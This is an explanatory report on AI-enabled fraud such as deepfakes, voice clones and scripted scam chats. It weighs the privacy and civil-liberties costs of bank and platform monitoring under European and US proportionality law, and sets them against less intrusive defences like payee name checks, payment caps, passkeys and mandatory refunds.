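# Monitoring people to stop AI-enabled fraud: costs to civil liberties and the design of proportionate defences

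## AI-enabled fraud and the systems that watch for it

In AI-enabled fraud, criminals use AI to write messages, clone a voice or face, forge documents or converse with the victim. Most of the underlying crimes are old, such as fake investments, romance scams and calls from people pretending to be from the victim's bank. Banks, phone companies, online platforms and governments defend against them largely by collecting data about customers and searching it for signs of crime. This monitoring covers everyone because nobody knows in advance whom a criminal will deceive or which account will receive the stolen money.

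Fraud monitoring places a burden on everyone it covers, and almost all of them are innocent. Payment records show which clinic, church or political party a person gives money to, and a mistake by a bank's software can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Whether a defence justifies that burden, which lawyers call the question of proportionality, depends on how much fraud it stops and whether a less intrusive one would work as well. Judging this requires some knowledge of how a scam proceeds and which parts of it each organisation can observe.

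### One scam, from advert to cash-out

Consider an investment scam, the type that cost British victims the most in 2025. The example is a composite of steps from documented cases.

A woman in her sixties sees a video on social media in which a well-known businessman recommends a fund. The video is a deepfake, meaning synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the inter-governmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, describes a case in which criminals faked an entire news broadcast. In it, trusted anchors appeared to report on a fraudulent firm's share offering. Other scams start with a phone call, such as the "distress scam", in which the victim hears a clone of a grandchild's voice saying they have had an accident and need money at once.

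The advert leads to a chat, which the criminal soon proposes moving to an encrypted messaging app, out of reach of the platform's safeguards. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of the scam trade in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers, and repeatedly heard the same routine. The criminals send friendly messages every day for weeks or months, then introduce the victim to a trading website that displays invented profits. One worker said a replica site cost a little over $200. Early on, the criminals convince the victim by allowing a small withdrawal.

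She then opens the banking app on her own phone, enters her password and sends £2,000 to the account her new friend has named. Over the next month she sends more. This is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal deceives the victim into sending the money. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, gives an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam, and its figures work out at nearly four per investment scam.

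Her money goes to a mule account, a bank account that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money, with or without its owner's knowledge. The owner may be a student who rented it out, or may not exist. FATF's deepfake report describes criminals who opened accounts under "hybrid" identities, part victim and part suspect. According to FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), a growing number of schemes have their mule networks and purchased accounts in place from the outset. From the mule account, the money moves through further accounts and often into cryptocurrency, so it has to be recovered quickly. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, citing the FBI's annual figures, reports that the bureau's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in stolen transfers it tried to freeze in 2025, or 58%.

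Each organisation along this route has a different piece of the evidence.

| Who | What they can normally see | What they normally cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The advert, the advertiser's account and payment details, who clicked | The chat after it moves elsewhere; the payment |
| Phone company | Which number called or texted, when and for how long | Whether the voice was real; anything inside an encrypted app |
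| Sending bank | The customer's payment history, device and login; the amount; whether the payee is new | Why she is paying; how the payee's account behaves |
| Receiving bank | The mule's identity documents, the age of the account, money arriving and leaving | That the sender was the victim of a lie |
| State | Reports from victims and firms; records it orders firms to hand over | Most of the above, until the money has gone |

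The sending bank may know that a £2,000 payment is unusual for its customer but not that the receiving account is three days old. The receiving bank knows the account's age but doesn't know the sender. Most proposals for new anti-fraud monitoring would fill such gaps, either by collecting more data or by combining what different firms already hold.

### From checking identity to watching behaviour

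Banks were monitoring customers long before AI. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require financial firms to monitor customers and report suspected criminal money. Firms start with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover a customer's identity and background and continue during the relationship. These checks can involve a passport, an address and now often a selfie, which deepfakes can sometimes defeat. When a customer's transactions look wrong, the firm files a confidential suspicious activity report with the state's financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses such reports. Firms file very large numbers of them. FATF now wants countries to use this monitoring and reporting system against fraud. According to FATF (2026), 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those it has assessed, identify fraud as a major money-laundering risk.

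AML checks traditionally focus on where money came from and can be done slowly. To stop a scam, a bank must decide within seconds whether to let a payment leave, so it relies on metadata and risk scores. Metadata is data about an action other than its content, such as who paid or called whom, when, from which device and from where. A risk score is a number estimating how likely a payment, account or person is to be involved in fraud. Suppose the £2,000 goes to a new payee, late at night, while the customer's phone is on a long call. Each of these facts is harmless alone but raises the score a little. If the score passes a level the bank has chosen, the system produces an alert, and the bank warns the customer, phones them or delays the payment.

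Identity checks work well against unauthorised fraud, in which a third party makes the payment. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The same checks are almost useless against authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer makes the payment.

Checking the payee helps only with some APP scams. UK Finance separates "malicious redirection", where the victim means to pay a genuine solicitor or builder and the criminal substitutes another account, from "malicious payee" fraud, where the money goes exactly where the victim intended and the fund or the lover is a fiction. A service that compares the payee's name with the account can catch a redirection. It has nothing to catch when the victim wants to pay the name on the screen, and a victim who trusts the payee tends to click through warnings as well. Redirection has shrunk from over half of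 British APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter, while malicious-payee losses rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. (Part of that rise is old crime surfacing late, since victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise.)

The bank has to judge whether its real customer is acting under someone's influence, and the evidence is her behaviour, such as a departure from her usual payments or hesitation on a screen she normally passes in seconds. Banks also have a financial reason to monitor behaviour, because since October 2024 British rules have required payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. Companies that sell fraud detection also promote behavioural monitoring. Two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, provided the foreword to the UK Finance report that urges banks to adopt "behavioural intelligence".

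Moving from identity checks to behavioural monitoring is a large change for privacy. An identity check happens at particular moments and answers one narrow question, whereas monitoring is continuous and requires a record of what is normal for each customer, including the great majority whom criminals will never approach.

### How much of it is AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes fraud reports from the public. Reported losses for 2025 were $20.877 billion. IC3 also counted complaints involving AI for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of reported losses.

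The FBI reasonably regards the figure as an undercount. Its analysts applied the AI label only where the complainant had mentioned AI, and victims who never suspected that a voice or chat partner was AI would not have mentioned it. Investment fraud is the clearest example, with $632 million of its $8.6 billion in losses labelled as AI-related. The label can also overcount, because a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" fund may mention AI even though a person wrote every message. The 4% is therefore a poor estimate of AI's share. It is more likely too low than too high, but the size of the error is unknown.

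The Consumer Federation of America estimates Americans' true losses to online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, of which AI-enabled fraud accounts for $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The AI-enabled share is still about 4%, as one would expect if the estimate applied the same multiplier for unreported crime to every category.

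UK Finance counted 248,070 authorised push payment (APP) cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% on the year. It traces 66% of cases and 32% of losses to online sources, and 17% of cases and 28% of losses to telecoms. These figures come from a subset of closed cases and rely on what victims told their banks, and UK Finance says they are not definitive. The origin of a quarter of the losses is unknown. UK Finance also has a stake in these percentages, which it cites when arguing that technology and phone companies should help to pay.

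None of the British categories records whether AI was used, but in its press release UK Finance (2026) names AI among the advances behind the surge in authorised fraud. Its own data give this mixed support. Investment scams, where deepfaked celebrities would be most expected, grew by 40% in value. But losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, even though a convincing synthetic voice ought to help a great deal in these scams. And 71% of all APP cases were purchase scams, averaging £671, which hardly require AI because the victim pays for something, such as a phone or a holiday let, that never existed.

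FATF's deepfake report describes a serious and growing threat. FATF says deepfakes were once rare, but anyone with a smartphone can now make a convincing one in minutes. It considers exposure greatest where firms verify customers remotely by face or video, where their systems cannot recognise synthetic media, and where accounts cross borders. The report draws on an expert roundtable in June 2025 and on cases from unnamed countries, so it shows that such frauds happen but not how often. Sources also disagree about the loss in the best-known case, a faked video conference of senior executives. FATF puts it at US$25 million. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same fraud, in Hong Kong, and gives the loss as 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2 million. The news story it cites has "$25 Million" in its headline, so FATF's figure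 is probably right.

The report's practical advice matters more for monitoring. Financial intelligence units told banks to look for rapid payments to newly opened accounts, withdrawals immediately after a deposit, one device used by several supposedly separate people, and IP addresses that do not match the customer's profile. These signs are all metadata, and each would reveal a mule account whether or not anyone had used AI.

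### New crime or cheaper crime?

Some argue that AI changes fraud enough to justify kinds of monitoring that would have been excessive before. Others argue that AI makes familiar fraud cheaper, and that the right response is to apply the familiar defences better. In informal feedback gathered by Open Banking (2026), British payment firms lean towards the second view, saying that fraud is growing more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally.

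Gressel and colleagues provide the best evidence that the change is large. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of staff worked only on finding victims and building their trust through scripted text messages, which a language model can do. In a week-long experiment, 22 participants each chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI agent more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample is tiny, and the experiment covered only the trust-building stages of the scam, not the theft. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, since each message is innocuous. This suggests that scanning people's private messages may work poorly, although the filters were looking for other harms and a purpose-built detector might do better.

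Research on criminals' own discussions suggests otherwise. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. It found AI in use in bot farming, approach emails and some romance scams, all of which were already heavily automated, but little sign of disruption elsewhere. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network, for 32 AI-related expressions and found them in 0.30% of posts and comments. Monthly mentions had risen twentyfold since the release of ChatGPT, but there were only three in total in the community devoted to defrauding banks and five in the one devoted to money laundering.

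Forum posts are an imperfect guide to practice, because criminals can use a tool without discussing it, and the Dread data stop in January 2026. More importantly, Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded serious organised crime, the group that Gressel and colleagues studied. The findings are compatible because small operators have changed little, while the large compounds have the motive and means to automate.

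Scam workers currently drop unpromising targets early because months of chat are expensive. A machine that could chat almost for free would remove that reason, so there would probably be more victims, including poorer ones. That would make every effective defence more valuable, and it is a fair argument for spending more on them, but it does not show that any particular new item of data would catch more fraud. The payment would still have to pass through a mule account, where the pattern looks much as it did before. The argument for a new measure is strongest where AI breaks a specific control, such as a voice or face check, and there it supports replacing that control.

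Jagtiani and colleagues argue that the decisive change is speed. Wire fraud that once took two or three days of emails can now finish in under 90 minutes, they write, so banks should deliberately slow risky payments to give people time to think. This argument fits the faked executive on a video call much better than the investment scam, where the criminal has already spent weeks on the victim. In Britain, CEO fraud accounts for under 1% of APP losses and investment scams for 38%. The paper also cites a 2% fall in British APP losses in 2024 as a sign that intervening before payment works, but UK Finance's current series now shows losses rising 5% that year and a further 19% the next. The proposal may still be sound, and it intrudes relatively little on privacy. A bank needs some score to decide which payments to slow, but the delay itself requires no new data about anyone.

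## The legal test of proportionality

Slowing a risky payment burdens innocent customers, but far less than keeping a permanent record of everyone's payments. European courts assess such burdens by asking four questions. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Does it help to achieve that aim (suitability)? Does it go no further than necessary (necessity)? Does the benefit justify the intrusion, even if no milder measure would work (balance)? A measure must pass all four tests, so the inquiry ends if it fails one.

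### A bank that scores every payment

Take a bank that gives every outgoing payment a risk score, using each customer's payment history, device and login times.

Preventing theft is plainly a legitimate aim for a bank's monitoring. If the bank also uses the records for other purposes, such as marketing loans, each new use needs its own justification. Avoiding the cost of reimbursing victims is a legitimate aim too, but it can conflict with protecting customers. For example, closing the account of a customer whom criminals have deceived twice saves the bank money but does nothing to protect her.

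The suitability test is easy to meet, because the scoring only has to contribute to preventing fraud. But a score does not stop fraud by itself, and victims often ignore the warnings it triggers. The relevant evidence is therefore the money saved after alerts, which may be much less than the value of the fraud the software detected.

Whether a fraud score is necessary depends on how it compares with measures that need no score and with a score that uses less data. A milder measure makes a harsher one unnecessary only if it works about as well. Suppose the full score catches 60% of losses and a version without location data catches 58%. The bank then has to justify collecting every customer's location to catch another 2% of losses, which is much harder than justifying the score as a whole.

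Balance is the question most open to dispute because a prevented theft and a missed rent payment can't be measured in the same unit. A designer can at least count both and find out who they affect.

| Question | Facts that answer it |
|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The crimes the measure targets; every other use of the data; who gains financially |
| Suitability | Losses prevented after alerts, compared with losses without the measure; how quickly criminals adapt |
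| Necessity | Results of milder measures; the extra fraud that each item of data catches |
| Balance | Number and type of people covered; how revealing the data are; wrongful alerts and their consequences; how long the firm keeps the data; how a customer can challenge a mistake |

### The European rules and the passenger-data case

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the UK, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these rights only in accordance with the law and where "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on Charter rights to have a basis in law, leave the essence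 of the right intact, and be a necessary and proportionate way to serve a recognised public interest or protect the rights of others.

Both texts mainly bind states, so they matter most when legislation orders a bank to monitor people, as anti-money-laundering rules do. The main constraint on a bank that monitors on its own initiative is data-protection law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, which also require monitoring to be necessary.

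The closest precedent for scoring everyone concerns air travel. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking records of all passengers entering or leaving the EU to national passenger information units, whose software checks them against databases and against criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whose *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19 upheld the directive, but only if interpreted narrowly.

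The judges accepted that the directive created "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, which seriously interfered with rights. They allowed it on flights across the EU's external border because it was meant to find people whom nobody yet suspected, and exempting some groups would have shown criminals how to avoid the check. This reasoning also applies well to fraud, because if a bank scored only the payments of customers over 70, criminals would target slightly younger customers instead.

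On flights within the EU, however, a state may screen everyone only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited time and subject to independent review. Otherwise it must limit screening to routes or airports where there are specific grounds for suspicion. A justification for screening everyone in one setting therefore does not carry over to another. By analogy, a bank that can justify scoring every transfer to a new payee must still justify scoring every supermarket purchase separately.

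The CJEU also held that only serious crime can justify a serious interference. Fraud is on the directive's list if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, but states must still keep ordinary crime out of the system in practice. This is a problem for anti-fraud monitoring, because organised investment fraud is clearly serious while most British APP cases are small purchase scams. Supporters of monitoring can point to the combined losses, but intrusive monitoring set up to target scam compounds would be hard to justify if it were mainly used for disputes over undelivered phones.

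In 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five of every six people the software flagged were wrong matches, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) was at most 17%. The CJEU decided that these errors reduced the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the software had found some real suspects and officials had to review each match before passing it on. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, notes that the judges never said how many false positives (innocent people flagged) would be too many. A bank should not treat 17% as a safe level, because a customer whose payment is blocked before review bears the mistake, while a passenger whose file an official rereads and dismisses may never notice.

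The CJEU was stricter on self-learning systems. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the judges concluded that this excludes machine learning that can change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. That argument rests on one word in one directive, so it does not bind a bank's fraud model. The judges' other reason applies more widely. If nobody can explain why the software flagged a person, human review means little and the person cannot effectively challenge the result. A model meets much of this objection if staff test and approve each update and the model lists the main factors behind each alert, but a model that updates itself without review does not.

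Several further conditions carry over to fraud scoring:

- Criteria must count evidence in a person's favour as well as against them, and neutral wording is no defence if the criteria particularly disadvantage, say, a religious or ethnic group.
- Affected people must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although officials need not reveal the criteria at the first stage.
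- Officials may compare passengers only with databases of wanted people and objects, not mine whatever records they can obtain.
- The directive allowed units to keep data for five years, but according to eucrim's *Spotlight CJEU*, they must generally delete the data within six months unless they have established a link to terrorism or serious crime.

Civil-liberties groups thought these safeguards too weak. European Digital Rights (EDRi) doubted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that any police database could be free of discrimination, given how police forces compile them. A bank that trains its model on its own past suspicions has a similar problem.

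Payment monitoring by banks is easier to justify than the screening of airline passengers in one respect and harder in another. Airlines had to hand their records to the state, which is an interference whatever the state does with them, while a bank that scores payments internally uses records it already needs. But the CJEU found the essence of privacy intact partly because booking records cover only one area of life and the directive bans the use of sensitive data. Payment histories cover most areas of life, and a bank cannot easily exclude payments to clinics or churches.

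### Public registers of company owners

Five months later the same court ruled on an EU money-laundering law that required states to let any member of the public look up the people who ultimately own a company, including their nationality, country of residence and month and year of birth. In Case C-37/20, which came from Luxembourg, the judges accepted that fighting money laundering was a serious aim and that transparency could help, but they struck down the public access because it failed on necessity and balance.

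Under the earlier rules, members of the public had to show a legitimate interest, which journalists and anti-corruption groups could generally do. The European Commission argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the judges replied that this difficulty could not justify opening the data to everyone. They also found the extra benefit too small to justify the extra intrusion, since an unlimited number of strangers could now learn about a person's wealth. Authorities and banks kept their access. For anti-fraud systems, the ruling means that administrative convenience does not establish necessity, and that a list which is proportionate when only a few investigators can search it may be disproportionate once thousands of firms can.

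### The American route

American constitutional law has no equivalent four-question test for this kind of monitoring. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and legal disputes usually start with whether a government search took place. A private bank that scores payments for its own purposes falls outside the amendment unless it acts as the government's agent.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. The Court held that keeping records was not itself a seizure, and it rejected the banks' objections to reporting domestic cash transactions above $10,000. It did not decide the depositors' challenge to that reporting rule, because none had shown that they made such transactions. Justice Powell warned in a separate opinion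 that much broader reporting would raise substantial constitutional questions.

*United States v. Miller* (1976) went further, holding that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. This is known as the third-party doctrine. Congress responded in 1978 with a statute restricting federal access to bank records, with exceptions that include reports of suspected crime.

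*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited police access to records held by companies. The justices held that police had carried out a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone-location records from his mobile network. They reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank records, and that nobody meaningfully chooses to share them when modern life requires a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres, drawing on a service that logged users' locations about every two minutes. The justices held six to three on 29 June that this was a search, even though it covered only about two hours. They left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

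*Chatrie* does not overrule *Miller*. Justice Kagan's majority opinion distinguishes location data from bank records, but it also rejects the idea that people lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Those ordinary things now include paying through a banking app, so a customer could argue that *Miller* should no longer apply. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why location data are "not truly shared" with Google when bank records are shared with a bank. The court had passed up an earlier opportunity to reconsider the point in June 2025, when it declined to hear a customer's challenge to the tax authority's demand for cryptocurrency records, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to IRS summons* (2025).

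For now, American customers depend mostly on statutes and firms' own restraint for protection against payment monitoring. The government's access to customer data may also depend on which data a bank adds to its fraud score. *Miller* still governs payment records, but a continuous log of a customer's phone location looks much more like the data in *Chatrie*.

### Do customers consent?

Accepting a bank's account terms rarely amounts to valid consent to monitoring under the GDPR, though banks can argue that it does. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and a person must be able to withdraw it without being disadvantaged. AML rules oblige every bank to monitor, so a customer who refuses cannot switch to a bank that doesn't.

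A bank also could not offer customers a real choice about monitoring, because the owner of a mule account would be among the first to opt out, and a criminal on the phone would tell the victim to do the same. The data also describe the person receiving the money, who may have no agreement with the sender's bank. European law does not require consent, because the Charter allows data processing on another legitimate basis laid down by law, and the GDPR recognises strictly necessary fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Relying on legitimate interest raises the question of whether the monitoring is necessary, which treating a signature on the account terms as consent would have obscured.

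In America, the consent argument still has support from *Miller*, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stronger version of it in *Chatrie*. Google's location service was optional, and the government calculated that only about a third of account holders used it. The majority still refused to treat these users as having shared their movements, partly because Google's prompts did not explain how often or how precisely it would record its users' movements. A bank account is harder to do without than a location history. Consent does work for genuine extras, such as naming a relative for the bank to call about an unusual payment.

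### The duty to protect victims

Fraud threatens privacy, and so does monitoring people to stop it. The woman in the investment scam loses her savings and spends weeks confiding in someone who is recording her weaknesses. Other victims find that criminals have opened accounts with their identity documents. The European Convention protects property as well as private life, and its court has held that states must sometimes act against private wrongdoers. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), somebody had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. The court found that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life because the law there gave Finnish courts no power to make the internet provider identify the culprit.

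On this view, a state that forbids useful monitoring is not neutral, because it is choosing to leave some people unprotected. The argument is stronger for outgoing payments than for air travel, because the bank is often trying to protect the person it scores. It is weaker for incoming payments, where the bank scores the account holder as a possible criminal.

But *K.U.* concerned a targeted order after a known offence, and it leaves states considerable freedom to choose the means of protection. It does not require them to make banks score everyone. British contract law did not already require banks to question their customers' genuine payment instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's ordinary duty is to carry out such instructions promptly, even if a fraudster has deceived the customer into giving them. The justices left it to regulators and Parliament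 to decide who should bear the loss.

The duty to protect victims adds weight to the aim of monitoring and to its benefits when they are balanced against its harms. It does not show that monitoring is necessary, because a state can also meet that duty with an effective measure that collects no new data.

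## Measures that need little or no new monitoring

A bank can justify scoring its customers only for the fraud that milder measures would miss, so a designer should first work out how much fraud that is. CGAP, a research group that promotes access to finance, collected more than 120 anti-fraud measures for its survey *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* and kept the 56 with some public evidence of success. It concluded that nearly all of them rely on consumer data. But the amount of data they need varies enormously. Comparing a payee's name with a bank's records takes a second and leaves almost nothing worth storing, whereas a behavioural score needs a history of each customer.

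### Checking the payee's name

When a customer enters a new payee, her bank sends the name and account number she typed to the payee's bank. That bank compares the name with its records and replies that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. Each bank uses data it already holds or has just received. The only new disclosure is the real name on the account, which the customer sees after a near match. Banks therefore need to stop people from using repeated look-ups to find out who owns an account.

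Britain's largest banking groups introduced the check from 2020, covering about 90% of transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned. Other firms joined in 2023 and 2024. Euro-area banks have had to offer the check free since October 2025.

The effect of checking payees' names is hard to isolate. British losses to invoice fraud, in which a criminal substitutes his own account details for a supplier's, fell to £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. UK Finance says name checks and warnings may help to catch such payments, but banks strengthened other controls in the same years. Criminals get round the check by preparing the victim for a mismatch, for example by claiming that the firm's account is in its parent company's name. They can also open an account in a plausible name.

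### Limits and delays that customers set

A customer might cap her transfers to new payees at £500 a day, or ask the bank to wait 24 hours before sending the first payment to anyone new. The bank needs only her setting to do this, and doesn't have to judge whether a payment looks suspicious, as it must when it decides for itself which payments to delay.

How well a payment cap protects a customer depends on how easily she can change it. EU rules on instant payments require banks to let customers set a cap and change it at any time. A criminal who can talk a victim into a payment can usually talk her into raising the cap first. A better rule would apply reductions at once and delay increases by a day or more. Singapore's big banks go further and let customers lock part of their savings against online transfers until they unlock the money in person.

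The right level for a daily cap on payments depends on the type of scam. Dividing the losses UK Finance reported for 2025 by the number of payments gives an average of about £3,900 per payment in investment scams, £640 in romance scams and £450 in purchase scams. A cap of £1,000 a day would therefore interrupt many investment scams but few romance or purchase scams. Frontier Economics found some evidence that criminals have adapted by encouraging victims to make several smaller payments instead of a large one. This takes the criminals more time, and each extra payment gives the victim another chance to have doubts.

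Customers who set their own payment limits are probably the more careful ones. A bank can protect the others by making a modest cap the default and letting anyone raise it after a delay. Someone buying a house would then have to plan a day ahead, which is a small but real nuisance, and the bank would learn nothing new about her.

### Logins and calls that are harder to fake

Many banks confirm a login or card payment with a one-time passcode sent by text. UK Finance credits these codes with reducing the average loss per card-fraud case, which fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. But criminals still trick customers into revealing the codes over the phone or on fake websites and use them immediately, often to load a stolen card into a digital wallet, and remote-purchase fraud cases reached a record 3.2 million.

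A passkey replaces the code. When the customer registers, her phone creates two linked cryptographic keys, gives the public one to the bank and keeps the private one. At each login the bank sends a random number, she unlocks her phone, the phone signs the number with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. The phone ties the key to the bank's real web address, so it won't sign for a fake site, and she has no code to read out. The public key stored by the bank is useless to thieves, and her fingerprint never leaves the phone. Google researchers reported in 2019 that texted codes had stopped 76% of targeted attacks on accounts, while physical security keys, which work on the same principle, had stopped all of them.

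The weak points of passkeys are account recovery, when a criminal claims to be a customer who has lost her phone, and theft of the phone itself. Better logins could still prevent a lot of fraud. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, with account takeover and identity fraud driving the rise. Passkeys do not prevent authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

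Phone calls have a similar weakness, because a caller can often make a false number appear on the victim's screen. In the United States, the network where a call starts attaches a cryptographic signature with a grade for how well it has verified the caller's right to use the number, and the receiving network checks the signature. This requires only the calling data that networks already handle. But the signature doesn't identify the person speaking, so a criminal can still call from a rented genuine number. Older networks also lose the signature, and calls from abroad often carry only the weakest grade. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, decided in 2024 not to adopt the system for the time being, and has relied on blocking foreign calls that display British numbers.

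A simpler defence against fake bank staff is a notice in the banking app that shows whether the bank is calling the customer at that moment. Monzo, a British online bank, offers this. It needs only the bank's own call log, and it works however convincing a cloned voice sounds, as long as the customer checks the app. It can't help when the caller claims to be a police officer or a grandchild. In those cases, the best defence is to hang up and ring a known number.

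### Checking advertisers and sellers

Verifying advertisers places the burden on businesses that pay to reach the public, a far smaller group than the people who see the adverts. The platform checks who the advertiser is and, for a financial product, whether the firm is on the regulator's public register. The fake fund that the deepfaked businessman recommends would fail this check. Criminals can still hijack a verified advertiser's account or copy the name of a registered firm, so the platform also has to confirm that the advertiser represents that firm.

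The effect has rarely been measured. UK Finance reports that detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30% in a test where it shared intelligence with a major platform, but it doesn't give the starting level or the amount of money saved. Platforms also have a financial reason to act slowly, since they earn money from the adverts. Ruth Ray, UK Finance's managing director of economic crime, makes that accusation in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*, though UK Finance has a stake in the dispute.

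Checks on sellers address purchase scams, the most common type of APP fraud in Britain. These scams made up 69% of cases in the first half of 2026 but only about a fifth of losses (£66 million), according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The criminal typically persuades the buyer to pay by bank transfer instead of through the marketplace's payment system. UK Finance wants a law requiring marketplaces to verify sellers and provide secure payment.

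Requiring secure payment is less intrusive than requiring seller verification. With secure payment, the marketplace holds the money until the goods arrive, which protects the buyer even if nobody knows much about the seller. Verifying every seller would make someone selling a second-hand pram hand over identity documents to a platform that might leak them. A proportionate rule would require secure payment for everyone and full identity checks only for those who sell regularly or in large amounts. Neither measure protects a buyer who agrees to pay outside the platform.

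### Detection that stays on the phone

Google has built scam detection for calls into some of its Pixel phones. Software on the phone checks the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urging an immediate transfer, and warns the owner during the call. The audio doesn't leave the phone.

This design protects privacy but makes its benefit hard to measure, since nobody else learns which calls the software flagged or whether it was right. The design suits scams that follow a recognisable script over a few minutes. Romance and investment scams, which develop over weeks, are harder to recognise, as Gressel and colleagues' test of commercial filters showed. A criminal can also tell the victim to switch off the warnings or continue on another device.

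Detecting suspicious conversations on the phone itself protects privacy only while the result stays there. If the phone alerted the bank to a suspicious conversation, the bank would be monitoring the content of private calls, even if it never received the audio.

### Proving one fact at a time

An identity wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials and lets the owner reveal part of them. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. In a common design, the government scrambles each fact, such as name, date of birth or "over 18", with its own random number and signs the list of scrambled values. To prove she is over 18, the owner reveals only that fact and its random number. The website scrambles the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list. The wallet also proves that it holds a secret key stored on the phone, so a stolen copy of the credential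 does not work without the phone.

A dating site could use this to confirm that a member is a real adult without learning her name. But the signature is unique, so two companies could compare signatures to recognise the same person. Governments can prevent this by issuing many single-use copies.

Wallets will do less to limit the data banks hold, since AML rules still require banks to identify new customers in full. They help banks by replacing the selfie check, which deepfakes can defeat, with a signature that AI can't forge. Criminals can still pay a real person to open an account with a genuine wallet. Because wallets make proof easier to give, more websites may also demand it, and people would then have to identify themselves where they used to be anonymous.

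### Making banks repay victims

A rule that makes banks repay fraud victims does not itself require data collection. It gives banks a reason to prevent fraud and lets them choose how. Before October 2024, Britain had a voluntary repayment code. Signatories repaid 68% of what their customers lost to APP fraud in 2023, compared with 17% for non-signatories, according to Frontier Economics. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

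The victim's bank must now normally repay her within five business days, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who did not take enough care, but it can do neither if a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rules do not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts or ordinary disputes over goods.

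Banks repaid 88% of the money lost in qualifying scams in the first year, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports the same share for the first 18 months. That figure omits most losses the rules don't cover, so it overstates a typical victim's chances of repayment. Frontier Economics found that repayment rose from 54% to 65% of all confirmed APP losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main instant-transfer system. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record cases differently.

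One objection was that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Banks have refused only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator sees no sign of a change. The low refusal rate is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they doubted a customer's caution. A better reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed.

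#### Did repayment reduce fraud?

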